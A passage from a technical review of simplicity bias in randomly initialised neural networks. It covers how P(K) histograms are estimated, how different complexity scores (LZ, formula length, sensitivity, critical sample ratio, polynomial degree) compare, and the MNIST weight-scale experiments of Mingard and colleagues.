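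A histogram of P(K) has to include the functions that were sampled only once. These are valid draws from the network, and leaving them out would discard about 84% of the sample in the seven-input case. The remaining draws would all come from the most probable functions, so the network would look more biased towards simplicity than it is. Counting each distinct function once would make it look less biased than it is, because a function sampled a million times would have the same weight as a function sampled once.

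Valle Pérez and colleagues weighted their histograms correctly and could see the effect of depth with only 10^6 draws per network. Going from a perceptron to two hidden layers increased the share of complex functions, most likely because the larger network can express more of them. Going to five and then eight hidden layers shifted the distribution back towards simple functions. These are changes in P(K), which the researchers could measure without estimating the probabilities of most individual functions.

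### What the histogram leaves out

An empty bin gives only an upper bound on the bin's probability. An event with probability 3/N has about a 5% chance of never occurring in N draws, so an empty bin in a sample of 10^8 shows, with 95% confidence, that the bin's probability is less than 3 × 10^−8. The constant functions have a total probability of 6 × 10^−39 under the uniform baseline, so a network could make them 10^30 times more likely and their bin could still be empty.

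The histogram also does not show how many functions share a level. A level with 5% of the draws might contain ten functions or 10^30. Repeated draws of the same function give some indication, but they soon become too rare to help. Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu (2015) proved in *Estimating the number of unseen species* that a sample of n draws can, in general, reliably predict the number of new types only in a further sample up to about log n times as large. For 10^8 draws, that means a few billion more, far too few to count the functions at each level in a space of 10^38.

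A separate experiment can estimate the number of functions at some complexity levels. A researcher draws strings of 128 digits uniformly at random, scores their complexity, and multiplies the fraction at each level by 2^128. With 10^8 strings, however, a level needs about 3 × 10^30 functions to get one expected hit. The method therefore works for complex levels, but the sample contains no strings from simple levels, even when those levels hold an enormous number of functions.

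Differences within a complexity level, which can be large, disappear too. *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* describes two folded shapes of a short RNA molecule that have the same complexity score, though one is about 560 times more likely than the other. The probabilities come from a complete list of about a billion RNA sequences, so the difference cannot be a sampling error. *Low complexity, low probability patterns and consequences for algorithmic probability applications* ranks the outputs of four other systems within each complexity level. Almost every level includes outputs with the lowest probability found in that system.

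### Extending the histogram with a straight line

Mingard and colleagues estimated the simple levels missing from their sample with the same straight-line extrapolation they used for their 10^25 estimate. For uniformly drawn strings, they drew the line from the simplest level to the lower end of the sampled region. They knew the first point exactly because the simplest level contains only the two constant functions.

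The two ends of the uniform line are well established, but they are about 30 orders of magnitude apart, and nothing in the sample shows that the counts between them follow a straight line. At weight scale 8, the lower end is also uncertain. The extrapolated probability of the two constant functions together is about 6 × 10^−14, but sampling stops near 10^−8, so this estimate extends the line by another five orders of magnitude. If the true slope over that stretch were 20% steeper, the probability would be ten times smaller, and the error could be much larger if the relationship is curved.

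Dividing P(K) by the estimated number of functions at a level gives the average P(f) at that level. There are exactly two constant functions, so for them all the error comes from P(K). At other simple levels, both P(K) and the number of functions are extrapolated. Mingard and colleagues call the approximation "rather crude" and use it to get a sense of scale over the full range.

Even with exact inputs, this division gives only an average, which can be very different from the individual probabilities in a direct plot of P(f). If a level has 1% of the probability and contains 10^30 functions, the average probability is 10^−32, yet a function that appears twice in 10^8 draws has an estimated probability of 2 × 10^−8. Mingard and colleagues similarly found that their averages were lower than the probabilities of many directly sampled functions. They expected this because sampling finds the likeliest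 functions at each level, while the average also includes all those that never appeared.

### Checks on systems small enough to list

With four or five inputs, researchers can count functions exactly instead of estimating their number. *Identifying structural design principles shaping the computational abilities of recurrent neural networks* (2026) shows that this is practical for five inputs. For each of the 4.3 billion functions, it computes the degree and the influence of the input bits, meaning how often flipping a bit changes the output. For larger networks, it samples functions at random instead.

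Even when the functions can be listed, their probabilities still have to be estimated by sampling random weights. Mingard and colleagues used 10^8 draws for both four and five inputs. With four inputs, that is about 1,500 draws for each of the 65,536 possible functions, enough to estimate a function's probability well even if it is ten times rarer than average. With five inputs, there are 43 functions for every draw, so most never appear, but the constant functions appear often enough to estimate. Mingard and colleagues take the exponential rise of P(K) at weight scale 8 as a sign that the extrapolation for seven inputs is sensible.

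The five-input check is fair evidence for the general shape of the line but gives little information about its slope. Under the uniform baseline, the two constant functions have a total probability of about 5 × 10^−10 with five inputs, so the check covers around nine orders of magnitude, compared with 38 for seven inputs. The LZ score is also less regular on short strings, a disadvantage of the small systems that Mingard and colleagues acknowledge.

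Another option is to list the weights instead of the functions. *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* does this for a perceptron with seven inputs, allowing each of the seven weights and the threshold term only eight values. A computer can run through all 2^24 settings (about 16.8 million) and count how many produce each function, so the resulting values of P(f) have no sampling error. They show a simplicity bias similar to the one found by sampling continuous weights, although the upper edge of the plot has a slightly different shape. This is good evidence that the bias is not an artefact of sampling, but only for a perceptron, which can compute very few of the seven-input functions.

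### Simple functions that rarely appear

A sample can show that a simple function is rare only if someone thinks to look for that function. Mingard and colleagues did this with the five-input function whose output string is 1001 repeated eight times. They contrast it with another simple function, 0011 repeated eight times, which copies the fourth input. The two have the same LZ score because the method splits each string into four patterns.

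The function 1001 repeated eight times did not appear in 10^8 draws at weight scale 1, so its probability is below 3 × 10^−8 with 95% confidence. Its probability under the uniform baseline is 2.3 × 10^−10, about 130 times lower than this limit, so we would need about 13 billion draws without a hit to conclude that the network produces it less often than the baseline. Symmetry can tighten the limit without more draws. The function outputs 1 when the last two inputs agree, but the network treats all five inputs alike, so the same rule is equally likely for any of the ten pairs of inputs. Swapping 0s and 1s in the output doesn't change the probability either, because the weights are as likely to be negative as positive, so there are twenty equally probable functions. If none of them appeared in the 10^8 draws, the limit for each would fall to 1.5 × 10^−9, which is still above the baseline.

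The function is probably rare because its output changes whenever either of the last two inputs changes. At this weight scale, the network tends to give similar inputs the same output, which makes such a function less likely, however short its description.

Simple but rare outputs are common in other systems, and *Low complexity, low probability patterns and consequences for algorithmic probability applications* gives two reasons to think they are real. They remain when researchers list every input, so more sampling would not remove them. Patterns that the LZ score does not capture cannot explain them either, because missing those patterns would make simple outputs look complex and put them above the bound on P(f) instead of far below it.

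The same paper measured how much these outputs weaken the link between complexity and probability. It compared pairs of outputs from a finite state transducer, a simple machine that turns one string of bits into another. The simpler output was the more probable one in 79% of pairs when the outputs came from random inputs, but in only 63% when they were drawn evenly from the list of possible outputs. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. Sampling random inputs therefore makes complexity look like a better guide to probability than it is across the full list.

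This matters much less for P(K). *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* derives a limit of about 2^(−Δ+1), up to a constant factor, on the combined probability of all outputs at least Δ bits below the bound. For outputs at least ten bits below the bound, meaning at least about a thousand times less likely than it allows, the limit is roughly 0.2%. In the sample from the 2018 ReLU network, the combined probability fell with distance below the bound roughly as predicted. The floor at 1/N affects this test too, because a function seen once may be much further below the bound than its estimated probability suggests.

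## How the complexity of a function is scored

These experiments all measure complexity with a computable stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity, usually LZ complexity. Mingard and colleagues say there is nothing fundamental about choosing LZ, because other scores give similar results. P(f) does decline overall with complexity under the other scores, but the scores can disagree completely about particular functions, and the shape of P(K) depends on which score is used.

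The table shows five complexity scores for each of four functions of four inputs. The first function always outputs 0, and the second copies the last input. The third, parity, outputs 1 when an odd number of the inputs are 1. The fourth outputs 1 for eight of the 16 input combinations, in no particular pattern.

| Function | Outputs for inputs 0000 to 1111 | Label entropy | LZ complexity | Shortest formula | Sensitivity | CSR |
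|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0000000000000000 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Copy of last input | 0101010101010101 | 1 | 12 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Parity | 0110100110010110 | 1 | 28 | 32 | 1 | 1 |
| Patternless | 0010111101001001 | 1 | 24 | 15 | 0.56 | 1 |

The constant function has the lowest value in every column, as it should. Parity has the highest or joint highest value in every column, even though one short sentence describes it. On entropy and the critical sample ratio (CSR), a function that copies a single input scores at least as high as one with no pattern.

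### Label entropy

Label entropy measures only the balance of 0s and 1s. If p is the fraction of outputs equal to 1, the entropy is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The entropy of a Boolean function's outputs is 0 bits when all the outputs are the same and 1 bit when they split evenly between 0 and 1. If a seven-input function outputs 1 for only one of its 128 possible inputs, the fraction of 1s is p = 1/128 and the entropy is about 0.07 bits.

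A function with low entropy always has a short logical formula, because it can be described by listing the few input combinations that give the rarer output. In their 2019 paper on the perceptron, Mingard and colleagues prove that a function with n inputs that outputs 1 for t input combinations needs fewer than 2nt connectives (ANDs and ORs), or fewer than 2n times the number of 0s if that is smaller. A function with seven inputs and a single 1 therefore needs fewer than 14. A function with a short formula can still have high entropy. For example, the function with outputs 0101… has the highest possible entropy, but its formula is just one of the inputs.

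Entropy is not a sufficient score, because random networks favour some functions for reasons other than unbalanced outputs. In a perceptron with seven inputs and no threshold term, functions with 47 1s in their outputs have the same total probability as functions with 64. But the most probable functions with 64 1s are more probable than the most probable with 47, despite their higher entropy. Mingard and colleagues explain that very regular strings such as 0101… are possible with 64 1s but not with 47.

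Valle Pérez and colleagues chose target functions that all had an entropy of 1 and trained a small network on 64 examples of each. The error varied considerably and tended to rise with the target's LZ complexity. Entropy could not have predicted this variation because it was the same for every target.

### Lempel-Ziv complexity

LZ complexity counts the patterns found while reading the output string from left to right. Each new pattern is the shortest stretch that has not already occurred earlier in the string. The copy of the last input splits into three patterns:

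0 | 1 | 01010101010101

The third pattern runs to the end because everything after the first two digits repeats what came before. Parity splits into seven, counting the leftover digit at the end:

0 | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1100 | 1011 | 0

If N(x) is the number of patterns in a string x of length L, the score is

K(x) = log₂(L) × [N(x) + N(x reversed)] / 2

Averaging over the two reading directions gives a finer scale. For a 16-digit string, log₂(L) is 4, so parity scores 4 × 7 = 28. A constant string would split into two patterns, but the definition sets its score to log₂(L), as if it had one.

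With 16 digits, parity scores higher than the patternless string, which splits into six patterns in each direction. This happens because the strings are short. Each additional input doubles the length of parity's output string but adds only two patterns. With seven inputs, parity has 13 patterns and scores 91, about half of 179, the highest score among the random strings. The function that copies the last input scores 21. LZ complexity therefore reflects some of parity's structure, but far from all of it.

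The score is usually justified by its behaviour on very long strings. Mingard's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, explains that for a long string from a steady random source, the score per digit approaches the source's entropy rate, the average amount of new information in each digit. But 128 digits is not very long, so scores can exceed the 128 bits needed to write the string out.

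The factor log₂(L) is roughly the number of bits needed to point to an earlier position in the string, which is seven for 128 digits. The highest-scoring random string averaged about 25.5 patterns, so its patterns were about five digits long. Using seven bits for every five digits takes more bits than copying the digits directly. This stretches the top of the range, where most functions are.

Changing the order of the inputs can change the score drastically. If we list the eight inputs to which the patternless function assigns 0 before the eight to which it assigns 1, its output string becomes 0000000011111111, which scores 12, the same as the function that copies the last input. The function has not changed, but its irregularity is now in the order of the inputs, so the experiments use ordinary binary counting order.

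Some regular strings get very high LZ scores because their regularity does not consist of repeated stretches. Valle Pérez and colleagues point out that even a maximum score does not prove a function is random. In their experiments, networks generalised better than chance on some targets with the maximum LZ score, though not on truly random ones. They take this as a sign that the networks' bias follows a stronger notion of simplicity than LZ complexity.

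### The length of a logical formula

Formula length measures how briefly one can express a function with AND, OR and NOT. The values in the table count the literals in the shortest formula that is an OR of ANDs, where a literal is an input or its negation. The global negation of such a formula also counts. For the patternless function the shortest formula is

(¬x₁ ∧ x₂) ∨ (¬x₁ ∧ x₃ ∧ ¬x₄) ∨ (x₂ ∧ ¬x₃ ∧ ¬x₄) ∨ (x₂ ∧ x₃ ∧ x₄) ∨ (x₁ ∧ ¬x₂ ∧ ¬x₃ ∧ x₄)

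which has 15 literals. Logicians call this form disjunctive normal form, or DNF. The order of the inputs makes no difference to the length.

Valle Pérez and colleagues found short formulas with the Quine–McCluskey algorithm and counted the operations in them. The algorithm finds pairs of inputs that both give 1 and differ in one bit, and merges each pair into a single term that ignores that bit. It keeps merging terms in this way until no more can be merged, then picks a small set of terms that covers every input that gives 1. Finding the shortest formula takes too long for functions of many input bits, but it is practical for seven.

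Parity's terms can't be merged. Flipping one bit always changes the output, so no two inputs that give 1 differ in only one bit. Each of these inputs needs its own term with a literal for every bit, which makes 8 × 4 = 32 literals for four bits and 64 × 7 = 448 for seven. That is more than three times the score of a random seven-bit function, which Mingard finds needs roughly as many literals as it has outputs, or about 128.

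The score depends on which connectives the formula may use. If exclusive or is allowed, the parity of seven inputs can be written as x₁ ⊕ x₂ ⊕ … ⊕ x₇, which has seven literals, so its score falls from 448 to 7. Kolmogorov complexity can similarly change by up to a constant when the programming language changes. Here the corresponding difference is larger than the whole range of scores for typical functions.

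LZ complexity and formula length also respond to different kinds of repetition. Mingard compares strings that repeat 0100 with strings that repeat 01001. The first kind depends only on the last two inputs, so its formula, ¬x ∧ y, has two literals however many inputs there are. The second kind has a period of five, which does not line up with the powers of two in binary counting, so the output depends on the inputs in a complicated way and the formula grows as inputs are added. Their LZ complexities are close, at 28 and 31.5 for strings of 128 digits.

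### Sensitivity

Average sensitivity is the fraction of single-bit flips that change the output. With n inputs there are 2^n × n combinations of an input and a bit to flip:

S(f) = (1 / (2^n × n)) × the number of flips that change the output

The function that copies its last input has sensitivity 1/4 with four inputs and 1/7 with seven, because only one bit matters. A uniformly random function has sensitivity 1/2 on average, since flipping a bit changes the output half the time. Parity has a short description but the highest possible sensitivity, 1, because flipping any bit changes the output.

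Sensitivity also differs between the two five-input functions that have the same LZ score. It is 0.2 for 0011 repeated eight times and 0.4 for 1001 repeated eight times. The second function never appeared in the sample.

Valle Pérez and colleagues used a variant that Franco and Anthony devised in 2004 to capture how hard a Boolean function is to learn. It adds a second term, the fraction of two-bit flips that change the output. Flipping one bit always changes parity and flipping two never does, so parity scores 1 + 0 = 1. A random function also scores 1 on average (½ + ½). With the first term alone, parity would score twice as high as a random function.

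Sensitivity doesn't depend on the order in which the inputs are listed, but it does depend on which inputs count as neighbours. For binary inputs, the natural choice is to treat inputs that differ in one bit as neighbours. If we re-encoded the inputs so that one new bit held the parity of the old bits, the parity function would simply copy that bit and would have the lowest sensitivity a balanced function can have.

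Mingard, Rees and colleagues take Hao Huang's proof of the sensitivity conjecture, which ties sensitivity to several other measures of Boolean complexity, as support for the robustness of these comparisons. The support is limited because the theorem concerns a function's maximum sensitivity across inputs, not its average sensitivity. For example, if a function of seven bits outputs 1 for exactly one input string, flipping any bit of that string changes the output, but averaged over all strings, 1/64 of single-bit flips do.

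### The critical sample ratio

The scores described so far require the function's output for every possible input, which is impossible to obtain for images. David Krueger, Devansh Arpit and colleagues introduced the critical sample ratio (CSR) in *A closer look at memorization in deep networks* (2017) to study how generalisation depends on complexity. CSR is the fraction of inputs in a sample that are critical, meaning that the function gives a different label to some other input within a radius r.

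For images, Mingard defines "within the radius" as inside a box with sides of length 2r centred on the image, so no pixel value may change by more than r. The nearby input can be any array of pixel values in the box, even one that isn't in the dataset or that looks to a person just like the original. If the image is critical, a decision boundary, where the network's label changes, passes through the box. CSR is therefore a rough estimate of how densely these boundaries fill the region around the data.

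A program cannot check the whole box, because a CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 pixel values and the box contains every combination of small changes to them. It has to search instead, typically by changing the image in small steps in a direction that makes a different label more likely. An image is certainly critical if the search finds a different label, but the search may miss one that exists. The measured CSR can therefore be too low for the sample but never too high. The search may also fail more often on one network than on another, and part of the measured difference between them would then come from the search.

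The radius matters just as much. Suppose the inputs are ten evenly spaced points on a line, from 0.05 to 0.95, and the label changes once, at 0.5. With a radius of 0.04, no point is critical and CSR is 0. With a radius of 0.1, the two points nearest the boundary are critical and CSR is 0.2. CSR rises to 0.6 with a radius of 0.3 and to 1 with a radius of 0.5, where a function whose label changed nine times would also score 1. A useful radius has to lie between these extremes, and CSR values measured with different radii are not comparable.

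CSR also doesn't measure what a network does far from the sampled inputs. Two networks that behave identically near every photograph in the sample would get the same score, even if they behaved completely differently on all other images. This may be an advantage for classifying photographs, since behaviour on random pixels hardly matters. But it means that CSR depends on the dataset as well as the function, unlike Kolmogorov complexity.

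Computing the CSR of a Boolean function requires no search. Valle Pérez and colleagues define it for these functions as the fraction of all inputs that have a one-bit neighbour with a different output. In a uniformly random function of seven inputs, all seven neighbours of an input agree with it with probability (1/2)^7, so the average CSR is 127/128 and most functions score close to the maximum of 1.

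A function that copies the last of its seven input bits has a Boolean critical sample ratio (CSR) of 1, because flipping that bit always changes the output, which makes every input critical. Parity also scores 1, although flipping any of the seven bits changes its output. Boolean CSR is the fraction of inputs that have at least one neighbour with a different label, regardless of how many such neighbours each input has. It can identify functions that are constant over large regions, but it cannot rank functions without such regions.

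### How far the scores agree

Valle Pérez and colleagues plotted the scores against one another for the functions that appeared in 10^8 draws from their seven-input ReLU network. All the scores correlated, though they detect different regularities. Plots of P(f) against each score also looked similar, and no function with a high P(f) had a high score. This makes it unlikely that simplicity bias is an artefact of using LZ complexity.

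Part of the agreement between the scores follows from their definitions. A function with only a few 1s has low entropy and a short formula. Each 1 has seven neighbours, so a function with t 1s has sensitivity at most 2t/128 and CSR at most 8t/128. Functions with few 1s are therefore simple by every score, and random networks produce many of them. This makes the correlations less informative than they would be for functions with an even balance of 0s and 1s, where the scores in the table diverge.

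The sample contains only functions that the network produced, so it is unlikely to include functions such as parity, on which the scores disagree most. Agreement within the sample is enough to show that the functions the network is likely to produce are simple in several senses, but it gives little reason to expect the scores to agree across all 2^128 functions.

Even scores that rank functions similarly can give P(K) a different shape. Mingard computed P(K) for seven-input functions from a network with one hidden layer. The distribution had a long, nearly flat stretch with LZ complexity and a much shorter one with formula length. A third score, twice the number of terms in the shortest formula, did not give the expected pattern. Mingard suggests that it might give that pattern with more inputs than anyone can sample.

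Mingard and colleagues wrote in the supplement to their 2025 article that they knew of no such comparison of complexity measures for popular image datasets such as MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10. Their image experiments use CSR, and we can't infer from the agreement among scores on Boolean functions that another score would give the same result on images.

### When simplicity is defined by probability

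A score can only test for simplicity bias if its definition does not already contain the answer. Suppose we define the complexity of a function as

K(f) = −log₂ P(f)

If the complexity of a function were defined as K(f) = −log₂ P(f), then P(f) = 2^(−K(f)) would hold exactly for every network and every distribution of weights. It would also hold for the random-table map of Dingle and colleagues, which was strongly biased but whose likely outputs were no simpler than the others. Every biased map would have simplicity bias by definition, so no experiment could find a counterexample.

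The ranking used in the comparison with Zipf's law is a milder version of this, since it defines the most probable functions as the simplest. Mingard describes the rank score as uninterpretable and specific to one architecture, because different networks rank the functions differently even when they all follow Zipf's law. The thesis concludes that no single complexity ranking applies to all learning systems.

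Choosing among independent scores can also introduce circularity. Sensitivity accounts for the rarity of 1001 repeated eight times, and LZ complexity does not. An experimenter might reasonably conclude that networks are biased towards insensitive functions. But declaring sensitivity the proper measure of simplicity because it fits the network better would make the definition depend on the data. Valle Pérez and colleagues reduce this risk by reporting several scores, some of which existed long before the experiment.

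### Complexity relative to a network

Some researchers define complexity by probability on purpose and then prove what it corresponds to. Głuch and Urbanke (2023), in *Bayes Complexity of Learners vs Overfitting*, study networks with numerical outputs, for which an exact match with a target function g usually has probability zero. They therefore ask how likely random weights are to come close:

χ(g, ε) = −log Pr[ average of (g(x) − f_θ(x))² ≤ ε² ]

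Here f_θ is the function computed with random weights θ, the average is over the distribution of inputs, and ε is the tolerance. A function has high complexity if few weight settings approximate it.

Głuch and Urbanke also define a limiting complexity, which describes how fast this probability shrinks as the tolerance ε shrinks. If matching g requires setting d separate quantities to within about ε, the probability shrinks like ε^d and the limiting complexity is d. For a network with one input and one hidden layer of ReLU units, they show that the limiting complexity of a function made of straight segments is the number of points where its slope changes. A straight line is therefore simpler than a zigzag, even though the definition doesn't mention shape.

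The same definition gives a very different result for a linear model, which adds up a fixed set of curves with adjustable weights. With ten curves, every function the model can produce has a limiting complexity of about 10, whether it is flat or highly irregular, because all ten weights have to be right. Whether a function's improbability matches its ordinary complexity therefore depends on the setting. For the network, Głuch and Urbanke chose a non-standard parametrisation, with the positions of the bends drawn uniformly, to simplify the proofs.

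Mingard does the opposite and builds a network in which an independent score has a direct meaning. Each first-layer weight is −1, 0 or 1, and each hidden unit computes one AND. For x₁ ∧ ¬x₃, the weights on x₁ and x₃ are 1 and −1, and the rest are 0. The threshold term is 1 minus the number of weights equal to 1, so it is 0 here. The unit outputs 1 only when x₁ is 1 and x₃ is 0. The second layer combines the hidden units with an OR, and a global sign can negate the result.

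Each non-zero weight in the first layer corresponds to one literal in the formula, so the smallest number of non-zero first-layer weights needed to compute a function equals the length of its shortest DNF formula. These weights can only be −1, 0 or 1, so the number of non-zero weights also equals the sum of their squares, which weight decay penalises in training. This exact link between small weights and short formulas comes from the way Mingard constructed the network and is not a theorem about ordinary networks.

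The experiment draws the three weight values with equal probability, giving zeros no advantage, so whether short formulas are more probable is a separate question. For four inputs, 10^8 draws produced all but 631 of the 65,536 functions. The constant functions were the most frequent, and functions with short formulas generally had much higher P(f) than those with long ones. But parities of some or all of the inputs were much rarer than functions with equally long formulas and few 1s. The score therefore accounts for only part of the variation in P(f), even though it is built into the architecture.

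Width also affects P(f) much more in this network than in ordinary fully connected networks on Boolean data. Each additional AND can only turn more outputs on before the global sign is applied, so a very wide network of this kind almost always computes a constant function.

### A score based on polynomials

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations*, propose a score for large networks that does not require listing functions or searching for nearby labels. They record the network's output along a straight line between two data points, then fit a polynomial to the recorded outputs. A wavier curve needs a polynomial with higher powers.

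The fit uses the Chebyshev polynomials T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on, which make the fitting numerically stable. T_k has degree k. If c_k is the fitted coefficient of T_k, the effective degree is the sum of |c_k| × k. The network's score is the average effective degree over many pairs of data points.

For example, let α run from 0 at one end of the line to 1 at the other. If the output rises steadily from 0 to 1, the fit is ½T₀ + ½T₁ and the effective degree is ½. If the output follows 4α(1 − α), rising from 0 to 1 and falling back to 0, the fit is ½T₀ − ½T₂ and the effective degree is 1. Doubling the outputs doubles the score, even though it may leave every label unchanged. A normalised version removes this effect by dividing the score by the sum of the coefficients' absolute values.

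Like CSR, the score depends on the data, but it covers the region between data points as well as their immediate surroundings. It also uses the network's numerical outputs, so two networks that assign the same label to every input can have different effective degrees. The score is therefore not determined by the labelling alone, unlike LZ complexity, which depends only on the Boolean function. Computing P(K) with this score would require grouping networks by their numerical outputs.

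Zhang and colleagues tested effective degree by training an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 27 combinations of training settings and measuring the gap between training and test accuracy. Effective degree correlated with this gap more strongly than did the overall size of the weights or two measures of sharpness (how much the error rises when the weights change slightly). They also fine-tuned a larger model on the ImageNet photograph collection, using a training method that blends pairs of images. Networks with higher effective degree again had larger gaps, but sharper networks had smaller gaps, the opposite of what was expected.

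These results support using effective degree to predict generalisation, which is different from measuring simplicity. The researchers tried other ways of weighting the coefficients and kept the one that performed best, and for each comparison they reported the better of the raw and normalised versions. They also reported the best radius for the sharpness measures, so the comparison is reasonably fair. But because they chose the score partly for how well it predicts generalisation, the correlation between low scores and good generalisation is weaker evidence that simplicity is the cause.

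## Image classifiers scored by their decision boundaries

The main attempt to measure P(K) for images is an experiment by Mingard and colleagues (2025) on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They scored random networks by CSR, the fraction of images that have a differently labelled input nearby. They explain in the *Supplementary Information* that functions on images have no easily calculated measure of complexity that is independent of the network. For seven-input Boolean functions, they could estimate how many functions have each score by drawing output strings at random. Nobody has a comparable count for CSR, which limits what a histogram of CSR can show about P(f).

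### The design

The networks are fully connected, with 784 inputs, one for each pixel of a 28 by 28 image, and ten outputs, one for each digit. They have 2, 5 or 10 hidden layers of 200 tanh units each. The digit with the largest output is the network's label for the image. The ten-layer version has about 519,000 weights, not counting threshold terms.

For each depth, the researchers drew 20,000 sets of weights at each of four weight scales (1, 2, 4 and 8). They scored each resulting network on 1,000 MNIST images by searching a small box around each image for an input that the network labels differently. The networks are untrained, so this measurement does not use the true digit labels.

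CSR can take only 1,001 values on 1,000 images, while there are 10^1000 ways to label those images with ten digits. Each draw needs 1,000 searches, which adds up to 20 million for each combination of depth and weight scale. The number of searches probably explains why the sample is 5,000 times smaller than in the Boolean experiments.

The published descriptions disagree about the number of classes and images. One part of the supplement describes the data as the full ten-class sets, and the figure captions give 1,000 images. The part on CSR instead describes "binarised MNIST" with 10,000 training images and 100 test images. If "binarised" refers to the labels, there would be two classes, and guessing would give an error of 50% instead of 90%. The same contradiction was already in the 2023 preprint by Mingard and colleagues. Ten classes and 1,000 images are more likely to be right, because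 even the passage on binarised data gives the networks ten outputs. According to that passage, its numbers also match most of the group's other experiments, so it may be left over from one of them.

The missing radius is a bigger gap, because without it we cannot compare these CSR values with those of any other study. The supplement does not give the radius or describe the search for a different label, but both can probably be recovered from the published code.

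### Why CSR rises with weight scale and depth

The article's main plot compares ten-layer networks at weight scales 1 and 2. Doubling the scale made high-CSR functions much more probable. The supplement plots the other depths and scales, where larger weights also move the distribution towards high CSR and greater depth adds to the effect. The researchers give no averages or other summary statistics for these results.

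In the chaotic regime, differences between inputs grow from layer to layer, so a pixel change too small to affect a shallow network's label may change a deep one's. If each layer multiplies a small difference by 1.3, two layers multiply it by about 1.7 and ten layers by about 14. CSR approaches 1 at the chaotic extreme, whatever the radius, and is 0 at the ordered extreme.

The result is less surprising than it first appears because CSR measures almost the same property that defines the chaotic regime. The theory of the two regimes therefore predicts the shift without reference to complexity. The Boolean result was more informative in this respect, because LZ complexity does not directly measure how small changes to the input affect the output.

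CSR can also be low for a trivial reason. A random network that labels every image a 7 has no decision boundary near any image, unless it gives a different label to nearby inputs outside the dataset. The CSR histogram does not distinguish such networks from those that divide the images into a few large regions. Recording how many images received each label would help to tell them apart.

### Error after training

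Mingard and colleagues also trained networks starting from different weight scales, using 1,000 images for MNIST and 5,000 for CIFAR-10. They used SGD with cross-entropy loss, which penalises a network for giving the correct label a low probability, and stopped once the network labelled every training image correctly. On both datasets, error on new images rose with weight scale and with depth, even though every network fitted its training data perfectly. In the supplement, they report similar results after changing the learning rate, the layer width and the number of images in each SGD step.

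These curves fit the idea that a weaker bias towards simple functions leads to worse generalisation. For MNIST, the CSR histograms show the corresponding change in the random networks. There is no published CSR histogram for CIFAR-10, so the link there depends on assuming that random networks respond to weight scale as they do for MNIST.

To vary the complexity of the task, the researchers randomised some of the MNIST training labels. They trained 1,000 networks to perfect accuracy on 1,000 images, tested them on 1,000 others, and plotted each network's error against its CSR on the test images. The main plots show 0, 25 and 50% corruption, and the supplement adds levels from 5 to 80%. With correct labels, the networks with the stronger simplicity bias had much lower test error. The gap narrowed as corruption increased, just as it did for Boolean networks when the target function was more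 complex.

It is less clear whether the narrowing has the same cause. In the Boolean experiments, the training and test labels come from the same target function, so a complex target makes both sets of labels complex. The MNIST captions describe corruption only in the training labels. If the test labels were left correct, the task on new images was as simple as before, and the plots show how much fitting noise harms each network.

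If the test labels were randomised as well, the accuracy gap would narrow somewhat even with no change in the networks. Suppose one network recognises 90% of digits and another 70%. If half the test labels are replaced by random digits, the first network scores 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 10% = 50% and the second scores 40%, which halves the gap from 20 percentage points to 10.

Unlike the Boolean plots, the MNIST plots also don't mark the target's complexity, so they don't show whether a trained network has found a simpler or more complex function than the one it was meant to learn. The target has no CSR to plot because the true MNIST labels are only a list of digits.

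### Why the histogram does not give P(f)

CSR depends on how a network labels the inputs between the images, which the labels on the images do not determine. Suppose there are two "images", at 0.2 and 0.8 on a line, and the radius is 0.1. One network changes its label from 0 to 1 at 0.5. Neither image is within 0.1 of that boundary, so CSR is 0. Another network changes its label from 0 to 1 at 0.25, back to 0 at 0.5, and to 1 again at 0.75. It gives the two images the same labels as the first network, but each image is within 0.1 of a boundary, so both are critical and CSR is 1.

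So far, a function on images has meant the labels of a fixed set of images. Under that definition, P(K) cannot be a sum of P(f) over all functions with a given CSR, because the same function can have many CSR values. The sum makes sense only if a function specifies the label of every possible input.

This also explains why there is no useful uniform baseline. A list of 1,000 random digits has no CSR. We could instead assign a random label to each of the about 10^1888 possible pictures of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 grey levels, but practically every function drawn this way would have a CSR of 1. Even if each pixel can change by only one grey level, every picture has at least 10^236 neighbours, and some of them would almost certainly get a different label.

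Comparing a network with that baseline would not mean much, because the network can compute only a tiny fraction of the functions on the list. If each weight is stored in 32 bits, the ten-layer network can compute at most about 10^(5 million) of the 10^(10^1888) functions. Any network that sometimes produces a CSR below 1 would look enormously biased towards simplicity compared with that baseline. A more relevant baseline would give equal probability to every function the network can compute, but nobody knows how to sample from it. Drawing weights at random does not work, because it gives functions unequal probabilities, which are what we want to measure.

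The same histogram can support opposite conclusions about P(f), depending on how many functions there are at each CSR level. Suppose 1% of draws have a CSR below 0.1 and 50% have a CSR above 0.9. If there are 10^100 times as many functions in the high range, the average low-CSR function is 2 × 10^98 times likelier than the average high-CSR one. If both ranges contain the same number of functions, the average high-CSR function is 50 times likelier. The location of the histogram's peak alone therefore does not show whether simplicity bias is present.

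The article's main claim is about the strength of the bias in P(f). For Boolean functions, Mingard puts the coefficient *a* in the bound on P(f) at 1 in the ordered regime and below 1 in the chaotic regime. The CSR histograms cannot be used to determine *a* for MNIST or whether the bias cancels the growth in the number of functions.

### Comparing two networks

The missing count matters less when we compare two networks. Let N be the unknown number of functions in some range of CSR. For each network, the probability of that range is N times the average P(f) within it. If we divide one network's probability by the other's, N cancels:

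P₁(K) / P₂(K) = average P₁(f) / average P₂(f)

Suppose one network has a low CSR in 40% of draws and a high CSR in 10%, while another has a low CSR in 2% and a high CSR in 60%. The average low-CSR function is then 20 times as likely in the first network as in the second, and the average high-CSR function is one-sixth as likely. The first network's bias toward low CSR over high CSR is therefore 120 times as strong, however many functions fall in each range.

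The MNIST histograms support a comparative conclusion about P(f). At the same depth, a network with weight scale 1 favours low-CSR functions more strongly than one with weight scale 2. The comparison does not show whether either network favours low-CSR functions in absolute terms.

The cancellation requires the same images, the same radius and an equally reliable search for both networks. Large weights could make the search less reliable. They saturate the tanh units, so a search that moves in small steps can have little indication of which direction to take. If the search missed more critical images at large weight scales, the true difference between the networks would be larger than the measured one.

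### The argument from the Boolean system

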